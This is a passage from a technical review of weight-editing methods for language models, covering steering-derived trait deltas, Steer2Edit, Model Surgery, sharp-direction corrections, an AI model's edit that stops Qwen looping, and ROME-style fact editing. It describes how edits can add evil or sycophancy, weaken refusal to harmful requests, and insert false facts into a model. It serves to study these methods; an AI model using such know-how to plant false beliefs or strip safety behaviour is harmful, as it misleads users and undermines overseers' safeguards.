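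A rank-one update changes a layer's output along one fixed direction, and only the size of the change varies with the input. *WAQS* (2026) proposes varying the direction too, using a quadratic probe, which is a classifier that scores activations with squared terms as well as linear ones. The probe's score rises fastest along its gradient. Because the probe is quadratic, this gradient is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so it changes with the input but can still be built into the weights.

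### Adding a trait

Perin and colleagues tested these deltas on the same Llama and Qwen models and the same three traits that they had used to test their contrastive differences. They changed only the attention output matrices, in bands of 6 to 17 layers, mostly in the middle of the model. They tried strengths from 0.01 to 0.05 and settled on 0.03 to 0.05.

The paper compares its method with four others. Ordinary steering adds a steering vector to the activations at one layer as the model runs. Steer2Edit, like the paper's method, calculates a delta from steering vectors. Task vectors and contrastive differences need fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 mini scored 200 answers from each edited model for the trait and for coherence, both on a scale from 0 to 100. For each method, the paper uses the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 70.

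| Model and trait | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free delta | Task vector | Contrastive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 | 14 | 27 | 63 | 96 | 91 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 | 62 | 89 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 81 | 95 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 | 9 | 5 | 62 | 74 | 66 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 91 |

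The training-free delta beat both other methods that need no fine-tuning in five of the six rows, and was less than a point behind steering in the other. It fell well short of fine-tuning only for evil on Llama, where its coherence was 70.6, barely above the limit, leaving little room to strengthen the delta. Perin and colleagues note that middling scores tend to occur when some questions reliably bring out the trait and others hardly do, so the 63 is probably an average of high scores on some questions and low scores on others.

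They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training-free deltas lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 77 to 60 with the evil task vector and to 36 with the contrastive difference for hallucination. Steer2Edit lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 8 points.

The method also worked on Gemma-4-E2B and Ministral-3-14B, raising evil scores from near zero to 84 and 69 respectively. On Llama, changing MLP matrices gave weaker control and less coherent answers, and changing early layers lowered MMLU scores more.

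Perin and colleagues checked whether the advantage over ordinary steering came from using more layers. They applied both methods only at layer 16, over a range of strengths. For the same amount of the trait, the model still kept more of its MMLU score with the delta than with ordinary steering. They conclude that changing the weights is itself an advantage. A likely reason is that the delta's effect on the activations varies with the input, whereas ordinary steering makes the same change at every token.

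### Suppressing a trait

The suppression tests used each edit with its sign reversed and its strength unchanged, along with system prompts that told the model to show the trait.

| Model and trait | Original | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free delta | Task vector | Contrastive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 | 79 | 5 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
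| Llama, sycophancy | 92 | 54 | 5 | 15 | 32 | 25 |
| Qwen, evil | 70 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 | 39 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Some of the low scores came from broken models. Subtracting the contrastive difference for hallucination cut Llama's GSM8K score from 77.1 to 0.30, but its MMLU score fell only to 64. The edit may have damaged the model's writing more than its knowledge, since GSM8K requires a written solution and MMLU only a choice between options. Steer2Edit's hallucination edit left Qwen with an MMLU score of 24, about chance level, and coherence near zero. The worst loss from a training-free delta was 5.9 points on GSM8K, also for hallucination on Qwen.

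These comparisons put the rival methods at a slight disadvantage, because a strength that works for addition may be too high for subtraction. A developer would normally tune the two strengths separately.

### Combining deltas

Linearity suggests that developers can suppress several traits by subtracting several deltas at once. Subtracting all three from Llama gave these results:

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
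|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 98 | 92 | 68 | 77 |
| Steering | 17 | 56 | 28 | 67 | 55 |
| Steer2Edit | 1 | 12 | 2 | 39 | 32 |
| Training-free deltas | 0 | 2 | 2 | 68 | 79 |
| Task vectors | 0 | 45 | 6 | 60 | 33 |
| Contrastive differences | 0 | 6 | 6 | 61 | 2 |

Subtracting the training-free deltas together suppressed all three traits and preserved both utility scores, but coherence on the sycophancy questions fell to 61, compared with 90 when Perin and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy delta alone. On Qwen, the same combination brought every trait score below 1 but lowered the GSM8K score from 79 to 70. Task vectors kept Qwen's GSM8K score at 74 but left its hallucination score at 32.

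The traits also overlap. Subtracting only the hallucination delta cut Llama's evil score from 95 to 26 and its sycophancy score from 92 to 51. On Qwen it nearly eliminated both. All three steering vectors come from comparing system prompts that ask for bad behaviour with ones that ask for good behaviour, and the suppression test also uses prompts that ask for bad behaviour. The deltas may therefore work partly by removing the tendency to obey such prompts. If so, the combined result is weaker evidence of independent control over the three traits than it appears from the table.

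### Tests unlike the original prompts

Perin and colleagues also ran tests that differed in format and subject matter from the questions used to make the steering vectors. These included Moral Stories, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. On Llama, 11 of 12 scores moved in the intended direction.

| Test on Llama | Delta added | Original | Delta subtracted |
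|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories (evil) | 45.7 | 50.1 | 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA, top answer (hallucination) | 35.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| TruthfulQA, probability of true answers (hallucination) | 52.0 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Agreeing with users on language research (sycophancy) | 97.9 | 95.3 | 92.1 |
| Agreeing with users on philosophy (sycophancy) | 94.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 |
| Agreeing with users on politics (sycophancy) | 82.7 | 83.5 | 75.3 |

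The exception was political sycophancy, which fell slightly when it should have risen. On Qwen, the politics test failed in both directions, but the other ten scores moved as intended. Most of the changes on Llama were only a few points, whereas the same deltas added 60 to 90 points on the original kind of question.

### Choosing which parts to change

Perin and colleagues choose the layers by hand and change each selected matrix as a whole. Steer2Edit instead scores each attention head and each MLP neuron separately. The score is the cosine between the steering vector v and the component's average output:

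gᵢ = cos(v, Wᵢμᵢ)

A score near 1 means that the component usually writes in the direction of the behaviour, and a score near −1 means that it usually writes against it. The strength for each component is

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ)·max(|gᵢ| − t, 0)/c

where tuning sets the threshold t and the scale c. Components with a score between −t and t stay unchanged. The others receive a rank-one update whose column is v and whose row is Wᵢᵀv, both rescaled to length 1. The row follows from the fact that (Wᵢᵀv)·h equals v·(Wᵢh), which is the amount that the component already writes along v for the input h. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens an existing contribution, on the same inputs that produce it now.

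For the earlier matrix diag(3, 1), the average output is (3, −1), and its cosine with (0, 1) is −0.32. With t = 0.1 and c = 0.4, Steer2Edit's strength is −0.54. The row is (0, 1), so the update reduces the bottom right entry of the matrix from 1 to 0.46. The average output becomes (3, −0.46), which opposes the behaviour less. A training-free task vector could push the output past zero by using the large first entry of the input, but Steer2Edit can only rescale what is already there. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* similarly notes that amplification cannot create a feature that is absent. This may partly explain why Steer2Edit produced so little evil in models that started with none.

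The method did better at strengthening behaviour that a model already had. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Sun, Yan and colleagues used it to raise the refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) from 50% to 88%, but average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 60% to about 66%. Ordinary steering that caused the same rise in needless refusals raised the refusal rate under jailbreaks to only 60%. When the researchers fully fine-tuned models on the same small sets of refusals, the models refused more jailbreaks but also more ordinary questions. Training a rank-1 adapter had almost no effect.

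The location of the edits depended on the behaviour. Refusal and truthfulness needed changes to a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning needed changes to many MLP neurons across the model. The method had to leave most components unchanged. When Sun, Yan and colleagues removed the threshold for selecting components, so that every component changed a little, Mistral-7B scored zero for both refusal and utility.

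In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) changed the input side of the MLPs instead. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the model's activations, and it was right about 90% of the time. The probe is a vector of the same length as the activations. Training it takes little compute because the language model's weights stay fixed.

An MLP's gate matrix has one row per neuron, and a neuron becomes active when its row has a large dot product with the incoming vector. Wang and colleagues looked for rows that point away from the probe's toxic direction, since their neurons are usually inactive during toxic text. They selected the 16,384 rows most opposed to this direction, out of 352,256 in Llama-2-7B, and added a multiple of the direction to each. Toxic text then activates these neurons, and their output moves the model away from toxicity.

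For each gate matrix this is also a rank-one update, with the column and row in the opposite roles:

| Method | Column (what the update writes) | Row (which inputs trigger it) | How the method picks places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-free task vector | Steering vector | Singular directions, with signs from the average input | Developer chooses layers |
| Steer2Edit | Steering vector | Inputs for which the component already writes along the vector | Cosine with the component's average output |
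| Model Surgery | The selected neurons, equally | The probe | Rows most opposed to the probe |

Both the probe and the choice of rows contributed to the fall in toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, adding a random vector to the same rows left toxicity at 41.2, and adding the probe to random rows left it at 15.0, against 5.2 for the full method. On ToxiGen, adding the probe to random rows barely helped, leaving toxicity at 74.5, against 39.9 for the selected rows. Wang and colleagues found that the probe is almost perpendicular to the average activations for mathematics and other test questions, which explains why the edit rarely affects them. The method was less effective on the much larger Llama-2-70B, where ToxiGen toxicity fell only from 84 to 68.

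### From weights back to activations

A small weight update can also be converted into a shift in activations, since the two have roughly the same effect. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trained shifts at the output of each block and came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained values.

Kunda and colleagues get steering vectors by averaging a trained delta's effect. To test these vectors, they trained rank-8 adapters for three styles of answer: long analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then tested every combination of the styles on three models and used classifiers to measure how often the requested styles appeared.

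Their vectors succeeded 46% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the best existing steering method and 27% for Contrastive Activation Addition. Most of the gain came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where they scored 65% against 25% for the best other method. The lead was 3 points on Mistral-7B and less than 1 on Gemma-4-E2B. The 46% average was achieved with an extra training stage that makes combined deltas behave more linearly; without it, the average was 43%.

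Combining the weight deltas directly gave 80%. The weight deltas acted in every layer and the steering vectors in only one, so the approximation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that developers who already have trained deltas should usually apply them directly. Converting them makes more sense when someone needs to adjust the behaviour while the model is running.

### Why some steering vectors push the wrong way

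Every delta calculated from a steering vector depends on the quality of that vector. Perin and colleagues' proven guarantee concerns a push along the vector, which produces the intended behaviour only if the vector points the right way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that a plain difference of averages had the wrong sign in most layers on three of the four tasks they tested.

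They explain this by the curvature of a loss that is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a suitable first token, such as "I" for a refusal beginning "I can't". They estimate the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss curves steeply in a few "sharp" directions, so a small movement along them has a large effect that varies from input to input.

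A small part of a steering vector can reverse its effect. As a made-up example, suppose a developer wants to raise a behaviour score, and moving a units in an ordinary direction and b units in a sharp one changes the score by 0.1a − 0.5b². The vector (10, 2) changes the score by 1 − 2 = −1, although the sharp part makes up less than 4% of the vector's squared length. Reversing the vector changes the score by −3. Removing the sharp part leaves (10, 0), which changes the score by +1.

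Azizi and colleagues do the same with real vectors. They estimate the 15 sharpest directions at a layer, which takes about 40 seconds on one GPU, and subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along them. This part holds only 1 to 5% of the squared length. The cleaned vector did better than the plain one in all 25 of their tests on generated text. The refusal results were the most striking:

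| Refusal of harmful requests | No steering | Plain vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The ranges cover different layers. A vector meant to strengthen refusal had weakened it, and reversing its sign was not enough to fix this. In all four refusal tests where the plain vector had the opposite of its intended effect, the cleaned vector beat the reversed one by 23 to 38 points.

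Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp part alone reversed the behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, on 53 to 100% of inputs. This is weaker evidence, because random directions also scored 60 to 86% in most conditions, and they counted an input as reversed if an unwanted first token was more likely than the wanted one, even if that was already true before steering. The tests on generated text don't have this problem, because they compare complete answers with those of the unsteered model.

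All of these experiments added vectors to activations. A weight delta built from the same vector writes in the same direction, so it would probably carry the sharp part into the weights. Removing that part before the conversion would take little compute. The delta would still need testing in both directions, since a plausible steering vector can make a model less safe.

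## A worked example: stopping a small model from repeating itself

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT describe a rank-one delta that stops a small language model from repeating itself. They released complete logs of the work, and several other groups have since rebuilt the delta or found different ones that have the same effect.

The model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 800 million weights. In its thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before answering, and it often gets stuck re-checking the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Alibaba warns of this in the model's documentation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

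Takehi and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to make the repair. They asked it to make Qwen better at mathematics without gradients or a training loop, and their prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra worked in a Python session that held Qwen's weights. It could also run Qwen up to 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts it chose. Its final edit changed about 0.016% of the weights. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell to 33%.

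### Finding the loop direction

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the steps from the logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of reasoning that made progress and a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles.
2. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token.
3. It averaged the vectors from the looping texts, averaged those from the productive texts, and subtracted the second average from the first.
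4. It rescaled the difference to length 1. The result is the loop direction, u.

This is an ordinary steering vector made from very little data. Perin and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers on each side for theirs. Astra found u in about 15 minutes.

### Editing the columns

The edit changes the matrix W that ends an MLP and writes to the residual stream. In Qwen3.5-0.8B this matrix turns 3,584 numbers into 1,024. Its output is a weighted sum of its columns:

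W·h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

The columns wⱼ are fixed, and the activations hⱼ determine how much of each one the layer adds for a given token. The number uᵀwⱼ measures how far column j points along the loop direction. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple of that part:

w → w − λ(uᵀw)u

Suppose a column writes +a along u. At λ = 1 the edit subtracts a and leaves 0, so the column no longer contributes to looping. At λ = 6 it subtracts 6a and leaves −5a, so the column pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. With u = (0, 1), for example, the column (2, 3) becomes (2, 0) at λ = 1 and (2, −15) at λ = 6. The first entry stays at 2 because the edit changes only the component along u.

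Every edited column changes by some multiple of the same vector u, so the whole edit to one layer is rank one:

λΔW = uvᵀ

Here vⱼ is −λ(uᵀwⱼ) for an edited column and 0 for the others. For each token, the edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream. If Astra edited every column at λ = 1, the new matrix would be W − uuᵀW, which is the direction removal described in the previous section.

### Choosing the columns and the strength

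Astra found v by trial and error, which took about eight hours. It applied each candidate edit to layers 15 and 19 and tested it on a fresh batch of practice problems. Barry lists the main trials:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | What a column that wrote +a along u now writes | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | about 9% |
| Every column, λ = 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Every column, λ = 2 | −a | 43% |
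| Every column, λ = 3 | −2a | 48% |
| Random direction (control) | – | 12.5% |
| Top 64 columns in each layer, λ = 6 | −5a | 55% |

Using a random direction barely improved on the unedited model, so disturbing these two layers was not enough alone to stop the loops. Accuracy kept rising beyond λ = 1, presumably because other layers also write along u, and the reversed columns offset some of what they add. Since each trial used different problems, the smaller gaps in the table may be partly due to chance.

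In the final edit, Astra changed only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights. The other 3,520 columns in each matrix are unchanged, which should limit the effect on reasoning that isn't looping.

### What changed in the model

GSM8K also rose, from 13.8% to 67.1%, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Astra had practised only on mathematics, so the IFEval result fits the idea that the edit helps wherever the model loops. On MATH-500, the unedited model finished about 7% of its answers and got about 8% right, which suggests that nearly all of its failures came from not finishing.

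The reported scores have held up. Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that an engineer at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, rebuilt the edit from the logs and re-ran the evaluation. In Barry's own test, the edited model scored 50.9% on MATH-500.

The edit appears to act more strongly on loops than on other text. In measurements from TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration that runs both models in a web browser, the push from the edit was about two to four times larger inside loops than in the rest of the same run. When TabbyML ran the edited weights over recorded loops, 15.9% of the loop tokens fell below 90% probability, compared with 0.4% under the original weights. This gives the model more chances to write something else and escape the loop. These figures come from four loops and one control, but *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports consistent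 results. On looping text, the edit cut the cosine between the residual stream and u from about 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15 and from about 0.25 to 0.10 at layer 19.

### Replacing the search with a linear program

Barry noticed that most of Astra's eight-hour search amounted to a standard optimisation problem. v should push looping tokens away from u and barely affect productive ones. The push on a token is v·h, which is linear in v, so both requirements are linear inequalities. A linear program finds the best values under such constraints.

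Barry took reasoning that the unedited model had written and labelled tokens deep inside a loop as looping and tokens well before any loop as productive. The program then chooses v to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to

- v·h ≤ −δ for every looping token
- −ε ≤ v·h ≤ ε for every productive token

where δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance to productive reasoning.

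A made-up case with two columns shows how the minimisation chooses which columns to change as well as how much to change them. Let the activations be (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one, with δ = 4 and ε = 0.5. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (−2, 0), which pushes the looping token by −4 and the productive token by 0. Changing both columns, as in v = (−1.75, −0.5), would also meet the constraints, but the sum would be 2.25 instead of 2. Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to set most entries to exactly zero.

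With real activations, no v satisfies every constraint, so Barry allowed violations but penalized them. To get a very small edit, he kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved again with the others held at zero. Each solve took about a minute on a GPU.

Barry tested two versions, one using Astra's u and the other using a direction made without help from a language model. To make the second direction, he used a simple repetition detector to label the tokens in Qwen's output, then subtracted the average for productive tokens from the average for looping ones.

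| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

(Barry's counts are slightly below 64 and 8 full columns per layer, probably because rounding left some entries at their old values.)

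The linear program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. This may be partly because it can set a separate amount for each column, whereas Astra's formula applies one λ to all of them. Both versions used the two layers that Astra had picked, so the linear program did not replace the whole search.

### Weight editing or activation steering?

Takehi and colleagues present the result as "natively" editing weights, and predict that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues reply in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026) that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering. The edit pushes the activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations.

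They are right about the mathematics. A program could leave the weights unchanged and add (v·h)u at the same point while the model runs, and the output would be identical apart from rounding.

The main disagreement is over what the result shows about Astra. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra worked on Qwen by writing Python programs and running the model. It read raw weights without tools only in other experiments, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Finding the fault in Qwen by looking at its 800 million weights would have been a new kind of ability. Honnibal compares what Astra did to the work of a human machine-learning engineer, but grants that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues likewise say that Astra behaved like a clever researcher using existing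 techniques.

If they are right, the edit is good evidence that steering with well-chosen data works, but much weaker evidence that language models can replace training algorithms. The edit should also share the known weaknesses of steering vectors. The vector u contains whatever else differed between the two sets of texts, and a difference of averages sometimes pushes the wrong way. The steering literature should also contain ways to improve the edit, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues did by training the vector v, which they call a sensing vector, while keeping u fixed.

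They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Barry's results suggest that this advantage depends on the rest of the method, since his direction from real output lowered scores by only about four points on the two mathematics tests and did not lower the IFEval score.

The delta is still just as useful, and an edit of this kind can be easier to understand than a trained one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), in which language models edited weaker models for other tasks, concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy".

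### Other ways to stop the same loops

Quite different edits also stop the loops, so we can't conclude that u causes them. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with budgets of 10, 25 and 50 runs. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% respectively. The edits changed the small model's output rather than an internal loop direction. They adjusted the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the thinking, and rescaled the last normalisation step.

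That rescaling has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random and that users can adjust without changing any weights. The rescaling alone raised MATH-500 accuracy to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the gain, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IFEval.

Reruns in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) led to edits in layer 23, the last layer. One edit subtracts a fixed vector in proportion to a single neuron's activity, and another changes nearly two million weights. *A Bias in Disguise* used gradients to find an edit in the first three layers that adds an almost constant vector, mostly at right angles to u. The smallest version of this edit changes 140 weights. The loops seem fragile enough that many different edits can break them, so an edit that works is weak evidence about what starts them.

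### Limits of the edit

The comparison with the unedited model also makes the edit look more effective than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that, in an independent re-run, the original model scored 44–52% on MATH-500 with thinking mode off, its default setting. The edit therefore made thinking mode about as good as the default mode. Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with easier remedies, such as other sampling settings.

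It is also unclear how reliably Astra can do this. Each budget had one run, and the run with 25 passes reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. Even the successful edit left a third of the answers hitting the limit. *A Bias in Disguise* found that it rarely ended loops within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, though that test also left out a sampling penalty on words the model has already used.

Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding an ability. When they tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Kundu's attempt with Claude did not improve Gemma either.

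Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, looked for the same limit in Qwen3.5-0.8B's ability to read images. Claude's edits changed how the model wrote but hardly changed what it could read. On English handwriting, for example, they cut word errors by about 40%, mainly by making the model add a space before punctuation marks, as the reference answers do. Arabic handwriting was harder because the model can barely read the script. Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's first choice would raise the correct token's probability only from 0.269 to 0.30.

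In the mathematics test, the search improved practice scores but lowered accuracy on a separate, harder test. Many replies were cut off at the 256-token limit, so Claude made the model more concise. The shorter replies left out reasoning that the problems needed, so accuracy on the harder test fell from 24.8% to 19.9% with the smaller budget and 17.1% with the larger.

Looping is an unusually convenient reasoning fault to repair, because answers that reach the token limit are easy to count and the model already had the ability that the loops obscured. Astra's edit did not change a value or a safety behaviour, and these experiments did not test whether it affected refusals or honesty. The closest Takehi and colleagues came was asking Astra which of two fine-tuned copies of Gemma was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts using the weights alone, and succeeded on all three pairs only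 when it could also see the models' attention patterns. Claude Opus 5.5 did better in Kundu's version, picking the sycophantic copy from the weights in all six runs, but neither model tried to remove the sycophancy.

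## Changing one specific response: locate-and-edit methods

Locate-and-edit methods, which researchers developed to correct facts, aim to change what a model writes about one particular thing, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Astra's edit to Qwen, by contrast, changed a habit that could appear in any long answer. Like the methods that start from steering vectors, locate-and-edit methods produce rank-one or low-rank deltas, but they take the row from the model's activations on a named subject.

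### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading an MLP as a memory in which a neuron's key is its row in the first weight matrix and its value is its column in the second.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and each active neuron adds its own vector, called a value, to the layer's output. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer's output favoured most was not the top token of any single value.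 A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in one neuron.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix W as a whole. The key k is the full vector of neuron activations entering W, and the value is the vector Wk that W writes to the residual stream. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key encodes roughly what the text is about, and the value carries the information the model retrieves about it. To change the fact, ROME has to edit W so that it returns a new value for that key and nearly the old values for all others.

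### How ROME works

1. Find the layer. Meng and colleagues run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then add noise to the subject's tokens so that the model loses the answer. They repeat the noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time, to see which vectors bring the answer back.
2. Compute the key k\*. This is the average input to W at the subject's last token, taken over 50 short random openings followed by the subject.
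3. Find the value v\*. Gradient descent adjusts the layer's output vector, leaving the weights alone, until the model gives the wanted answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it remains a tower.
4. Solve for the weight change that makes W return v\* for k\*.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so ROME edits an MLP in the middle layers.

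The last step has an exact solution:

ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the matrix before the edit.
- k\* is the subject's key, and v\* is the value that W should return for it.
- v\* − Wk\* is the residual, meaning the change that the output needs.
- C is the sum of kkᵀ over many other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. It records which inputs W usually receives.
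- The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row.

The update is rank one, and its denominator is a single number that scales it so that ΔW·k\* exactly equals the residual. Of the many deltas that meet this condition, ROME's formula gives the one with the smallest total squared change in W's output over the keys in C.

For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (1, 2). W currently returns (1, 0) for this key, so the residual is (0, 2). C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, which gives

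ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

The edited matrix returns (1, 2) for the key, as required. For the input (0, 1), which is at right angles to the key, the update adds nothing.

With real data, C is not the identity, and the unaffected inputs are those at right angles to C⁻¹k\*. Suppose the other keys are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that C = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The formula now gives ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, −1]]. This still adds (0, 2) to the output for the subject's key, but it changes the outputs for the other two keys by (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first update would have changed them by (0, 2) and (0, 0). The total squared change for these two keys falls from 4 to 2, although the output for (0, 1), which the first update left unchanged, now changes.

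Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, starting from the original model each time. After nearly every edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, as it did on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the statements just as reliably, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

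ROME edits work in one direction only. For example, changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it gives for Seattle. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact need not be the best one to edit.

### Many edits at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It collects the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and their residuals as the columns of R, and computes

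ΔW = R·K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ for existing keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A larger weight protects old knowledge more. The new values are no longer exact requirements, because the formula balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the identity example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's update is [[0, 0], [1, 0]], half the size of ROME's.

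MEMIT makes up the shortfall by spreading the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first works out what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, measures what is still missing, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that. It continues in this way up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

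MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, raising its accuracy on them from 26.4% to 96.7% and leaving its accuracy on unrelated facts almost unchanged. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left the model with 21.0% accuracy on the new facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

Developers who correct a model repeatedly can't put every fact in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to the same model. The model gradually lost earlier edits and unrelated facts, then failed abruptly. It withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME, which was more likely to break the model with a single bad edit.

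*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by restricting each update to directions in which the keys for existing knowledge have almost no component. The method finds these directions using keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, so ΔW·P multiplied by any protected key gives approximately zero.

Suppose that keys have three entries and the protected ones use only the first two, so P is diag(0, 0, 1). For a new key (1, 0, 2) with residual r, ROME's formula with C as the identity gives an update of r times the row (0.2, 0, 0.4), which would also add 0.2r to the output for the protected key (1, 0, 0). If only the third entry of the row can be nonzero, the row becomes (0, 0, 0.5), which still adds exactly r for the new key but nothing for any protected key. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates and changes to earlier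 edits, so its real updates add slightly less than r. Restricting the row to the third entry also means that the output for a new key that used only the first two entries could not be edited at all.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100:

| Method | False answer favoured | Same, rephrased | Truth favoured for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
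| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
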